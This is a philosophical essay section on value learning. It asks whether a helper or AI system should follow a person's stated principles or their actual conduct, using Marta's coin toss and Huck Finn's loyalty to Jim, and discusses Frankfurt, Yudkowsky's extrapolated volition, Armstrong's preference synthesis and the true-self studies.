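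Alexander replies that people also struggle in private. He has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters who eat a cupcake alone tend to feel guilty. He then argues that the cynical theory and the ordinary one describe the same facts. In both, the conscious mind controls what a person says and the unconscious mind controls what she does. The theories differ only over which mind has the "real" preference. Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it is potentially rational, knows about morality and has experiences.

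The choice affects how someone would help the wealthy environmentalist in his example, who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her SUV. They would help her sell the car if they trusted her words, or help her stop feeling that she ought to sell it if they trusted her conduct.

The two theories may be less equivalent than Alexander thinks, because they can predict different responses to an offer of enforcement. Caplan cites the lack of interest in StickK, a website where people stake money on keeping their resolutions, as a sign that few people really want to change. Alexander objects that if the unconscious mind controls actions, it also controls whether a person signs up. The same objection weakens the enforced coin toss as a test of sincerity, since a person too weak to obey an ordinary toss may also be too weak to accept a binding one. But temptation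 usually grows as the reward gets closer, so committing in advance should be easier than resisting later, and refusing to commit is still some evidence that the person doesn't want to change.

Some ways of expressing a principle also require much less sacrifice than others. Hanson points out that a single vote has almost no personal consequences beyond its effect on the voter's self-image, so people can vote for their ideals without giving up much. The environmentalist's vote for higher taxes may be sincere, but she could cast it just as easily if she only liked to think of herself as green.

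Huck is the obvious counterexample to Alexander's rule. His conscious mind knows about morality, but the morality it knows treats a man as property.

Still, even if the conscious mind is no wiser, stated principles have the advantage of being public, so other people can rely on them. If Marta and the stranger agree to toss a coin, he may trust the toss and give up the chance to bargain for the better task. Holding Marta to her word protects him, whatever she secretly wanted. She can also correct a helper who has misunderstood her instructions far more easily than one who has privately formed a theory about her motives. This is a good reason to enforce the toss, but it doesn't support returning Jim, because he never agreed to be a slave.

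### What a person would endorse on reflection

The economist John Harsanyi called the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had reflected carefully their "true preferences". Gabriel discusses much the same idea as informed preferences. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A has followed his request without giving him what he wanted.

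Information helps less when the person wants something unfair. A rough estimate from the experiments on hidden payoffs is that a little under half of the people who stay ignorant would choose fairly if told the payoffs. The rest would take the larger payment anyway, and a helper who followed their informed preferences would take it for them. Gabriel cites David Hume's more general view that good reasoning and full information are compatible with any aim, including harming oneself or others. Harsanyi left out sadistic and spiteful preferences when he added up people's interests, but that exclusion doesn't cover people who prefer $6 to $5 without any spite.

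Some philosophers think reason also rules out worthless aims, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel notes that they disagree about which aims reason requires, so a helper would have to take a side before acting for anyone.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt considered what people want to want. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to act on a different desire, and Frankfurt thinks the addict thereby sides against his craving. Other philosophers explain valuing in similar terms. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, give the example of a frustrated parent who wants to treat her child fairly but sometimes also wants to scream. On David Lewis's view, she values fairness because she wants to want it. On Michael Smith's view, she has to believe that fairness is good, and she doesn't value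 screaming on either view.

A weak-willed Marta is like the unwilling addict, because she wants her concern for fairness to decide what she does and is sorry when her desire for the ticket decides instead. A hypocrite in Batson's sense may be more like a doctor Frankfurt imagined, who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but has no wish to act on it. She may want to care about fairness because it would improve her opinion of herself, without wanting that concern to decide who gets the ticket. A helper who asks Marta whether she wishes she cared more about fairness will therefore get a yes whether she is weak-willed or a hypocrite. It would be more useful to ask whether she wants that concern to decide what she does the next time she loses a toss.

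Huck's endorsed desire is the wrong one to follow. He is ashamed of his loyalty to Jim and wishes he had the strength to do what he sees as his duty, so a helper who followed the desire he endorses would have to turn Jim in.

Yudkowsky's proposal might avoid this, because it changes more about the person. He wrote it to describe what a future superintelligent AI should do for humanity. The AI would extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says it is because somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve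 on Fred's behalf would not help Fred.

Huck also wishes he were a better person, but he thinks a better person would return runaway slaves. Whether extrapolation protects Jim therefore depends on what else changes. Huck would probably give up the principle if he learned what slavery did to people and grew up further around people like Jim, but he might hold it more firmly if he grew up further among the slave owners of his home town.

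Reflection can also produce excuses. The digit-memory experiments suggest that people use their spare attention to judge themselves more leniently. If a helper gives Marta a quiet afternoon to think about the toss, she may use the time to find a better excuse.

Years of thinking about meat and charity seem to have left ethics professors with stricter standards, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this worry. Perhaps a helper should trust reflection more when its conclusion would require the person to give something up. That would favour the ethicist's view of meat over Marta's conclusion that coin tosses are silly. But Huck's reasoning would have required him to give up a friend, and it was still wrong, so this test can detect some excuses but not a sincerely held bad principle.

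A helper can also change when the reflection happens. Before she knows who has won, Marta could say what a toss should settle. Or she could first make the rule for two strangers. Yudkowsky exposes Fred's excuse by looking inside Fred's mind and finding the hatred behind the stated reason, which he admits humans can't do.

The best case for this rule is Yudkowsky's modest argument that people helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they guess badly and are too eager to run other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be cautious in a different way. It should require much stronger evidence to do something that a person's distant future self would favour than to refrain from something that this self would regret.

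Used this way, the rule leads to much the same result for Marta as OpenAI's guidance. She gets a warning, but nobody secretly swaps the tasks. The rule would also give a helper some reason not to turn Jim in, if there is even a modest chance that a wiser Huck would be horrified. But a helper who shared Huck's principles would expect the wiser Huck to regret the lie instead.

### Which standard the judge should keep

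On reflection, the judge may conclude that she should hold herself and others to the same standard, but consistency alone doesn't determine which standard. Suppose she rates her own selfish choice 4 out of 7 for fairness and a stranger's identical choice 3, roughly the averages in Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2007 study. She can become consistent by lowering her own rating to 3, raising the stranger's to 4, or changing both to any other shared number.

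Asking her to change her mind as little as possible doesn't help much. If both ratings move to the same value x somewhere between 3 and 4, the total change is

(4 − x) + (x − 3) = 1

whatever x is. A helper could penalise large changes more by squaring them, and could give a weight w to the judge's view of her own act and 1 − w to her view of the stranger's. The best value is then

x = 3 + w

so the answer depends entirely on w. Equal weights give 3.5, but nothing about consistency requires the weights to be equal.

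The reason for the gap is a better guide. The digit-memory result suggests that 3 is closer to what the judge thinks before she starts making excuses, which favours the strict standard. But if she rated herself higher because she had a class to get to, Shea's test could show whether the class was only an excuse. If she raises the stranger's rating to 4 when she learns that he also had a class, the lenient standard was probably her considered one.

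Even a judge who has no excuses may need to become more lenient. If Huck blamed other boys for helping runaway slaves but excused himself because Jim was his friend, he would have a clear double standard. Someone who resolved it by applying the stricter standard to everyone would send all of the runaways back. In 2003, Hanson raised the same question about society, asking whether a decline in hypocrisy would bring people closer to their current ideals or to their current actions, and whether the result would be good. Whether it would be good depends on which ideals and actions he has in mind.

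### Keeping both commitments

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values, has proposed a way to combine conflicting commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI would infer most of a person's preferences, while people would supply the assumptions that make the inference possible.

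Armstrong starts from small comparisons people make in their heads, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor, and weights each by how strongly the person feels it. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, and these raise or lower the weights of the others. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains that the procedure works from the top down, so a person's views about how to settle conflicts can change how it handles everything at lower levels. But a higher-level wish doesn't always win. In Armstrong's view, a vague desire to meet some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy.

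Marta's coin toss shows how this might work. Suppose again that she values the ticket at 10 and acting fairly at 7, so she cheats when she loses. Now add that she wishes she cared more about fairness, and that this wish multiplies the weight of fairness by m. She should obey the toss if 7m is greater than 10, that is, if m is above about 1.43.

Suppose Huck's loyalty to Jim has a weight of 10 and his duty to Miss Watson a weight of 6. Huck wishes he were more dutiful, so the same multiplier, m, applies to his duty, and Jim is safe only if 6m is less than 10, or m is below about 1.67. Any m between 1.43 and 1.67 makes Marta honest and keeps Jim free. But if Huck's duty had a weight of 8, Jim would be safe only with m below 1.25, and no single multiplier would give the right result in both cases. These numbers are invented, but real ones would raise the same problem, because the strength of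 a person's wish to live up to a principle doesn't depend on whether the principle is good.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to putting everything on one scale. It argues that preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values, and that a single measure of utility ignores the possibility that some values can't be compared. Marta's ticket and her fairness may be similar enough to weigh against each other, but it is harder to believe that Huck's peace of mind and Jim's freedom can be measured on the same scale.

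Compromise works better when each commitment can be partly satisfied. Armstrong thinks preferences are rarely completely opposed, and gives the example of an altruist with murderous tendencies who does charity work and plays aggressive online games. The ethicist who eats meat could eat it less often, as the Riverside students did after their class, but Huck must either turn Jim in or not.

The main advantage of keeping both commitments is that a helper's mistakes do less damage. A helper who decides that Marta only pretended to value fairness, and so ignores it, will serve her badly if she meant it but was too weak to act on it. A helper who gives fairness less weight will at least notice when she can be fair while giving up almost nothing. If the two commitments get nearly equal weight, the helper doesn't know what she wants and should ask her before acting.

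### Seeing a "true self" in whatever seems good

People who apply these rules to Huck usually conclude that his loyalty to Jim reflected his true self. Psychologists have found that observers draw this sort of conclusion quite generally, and that their conclusion depends on what they themselves think is good.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published three studies of this in 2014. In the third, some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but concluded that homosexuality was wrong. People who locate the true self in considered beliefs should say that each man's belief was part of who he really was, and people who locate it in feelings should say that neither belief was. Newman and colleagues report that liberals tended to find the true self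 in the tolerant belief but not in the disapproving one, and that conservatives did the reverse.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. Participants read short descriptions of people who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. They said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from others, or from neither. They attributed 68% of the good changes, 54% of the bad ones and 37% of the neutral ones to the true self.

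The tendency is real but far from universal, since participants also attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self. One of the eight moral stories clearly showed the opposite pattern. In that story, 44% of participants attributed a boss's change for the better to the boss's true self, while 59% did so for a change for the worse.

The second study used changes that liberals or conservatives might be expected to welcome, such as starting to support the environment or becoming religious. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much each change came from something deep within the person.

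| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

This political effect was much larger than in 2014, although the rating scales differed and American politics had changed. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the replication as successful. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the study of the two men in conflict, partly because American views on its subject have been changing quickly. That study is the closest of the three to the cases of Marta and Huck, so the replication supports the general tendency better than it supports that study's result.

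Newman, De Freitas and Knobe came closer to Huck's case with a story from earlier research. Some participants read about a man who believes in racial discrimination but sometimes feels drawn to equality, acts on that feeling and wishes he didn't. Others read about a man who believes in equality but feels drawn to discrimination. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), participants averaged 4.41 when asked whether the first man really valued equality, and 6.63 when asked whether the second really valued discrimination. Both groups had the same kind of information about the man's beliefs and feelings, so the difference came from what they thought of equality and discrimination. The study had only 54 participants, but the earlier research had found the same pattern.

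Observers also see weakness of will selectively. In one version of another of the experiments, an assassin decides that it would be best to give up his job but kills someone for money the next day. In the other version, he decides that it would be best to carry on but can't bring himself to kill. He is weak-willed in both cases by Davidson's definition, but participants rated his weakness at 5.73 on a nine-point scale when he killed and 2.74 when he didn't. Many of them would presumably not call Huck weak-willed either, though he would call himself that.

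People's intuitions don't always fit Frankfurt's view, which creates a difficulty for anyone who defends it by appealing to intuition. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) imagines Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people agree that the craving isn't the real Sandra. But if heroin repels her, and she wishes it didn't because all her friends use it, people tend to think the revulsion *is* the real Sandra, even though she rejects it. Knobe says that when nothing moral is at stake, and she longs to study one subject but thinks she ought to study another, most people think the longing is the real Sandra.

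These judgments make the agreement about the ordinary addict poor evidence for Frankfurt's theory, because people would probably reach the same verdict just from disapproving of heroin. The judgments don't refute the theory, since Frankfurt can answer that people are mistaken about which desires belong to Sandra.

People apply the tendency to others as well as themselves, so it isn't simple self-flattery. The psychologist Nina Strohminger makes this point in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, and cites unpublished data suggesting that people think better of members of another group when they focus on those members' true selves. The habit may do more good than harm among friends.

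Relying on one's own values to decide which commitment counts is riskier when the designers of a value learner do it. Suppose they test their system on the man who wants to sleep with men and believes that he shouldn't. A liberal team will be satisfied if the system reports that he values the relationships, and a conservative team if it reports that he values his restraint. Each team will think the system has found what he really wants, when the report only matches the team's own views. The table of five cases has the same weakness. Anyone who thinks a rule fails because it sends Jim back is relying on their own opposition to slavery, which is an excellent reason to protect Jim but is not evidence of what Huck values.

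Designers could look for the bias by choosing a rule before they know what the conflict is about. They might know only that a person has an urge towards A but believes in B, and that he got this belief from his parents and has held it for ten years. If they change the rule when they learn that B is slavery, their choice depends partly on a moral judgment, which they could state openly as a limit on what the system will do for anyone.

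Gabriel similarly suggests that an AI system could follow a person's directions within limits set by moral principles, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. The main disagreement is then about which principles to use and who should choose them. Gabriel thinks people with different moral views need a fair way to decide this together, rather than a proof that one of them is right. In Huck's Missouri, a vote among the white residents would have gone against Jim, so a fair procedure would have had to include him.
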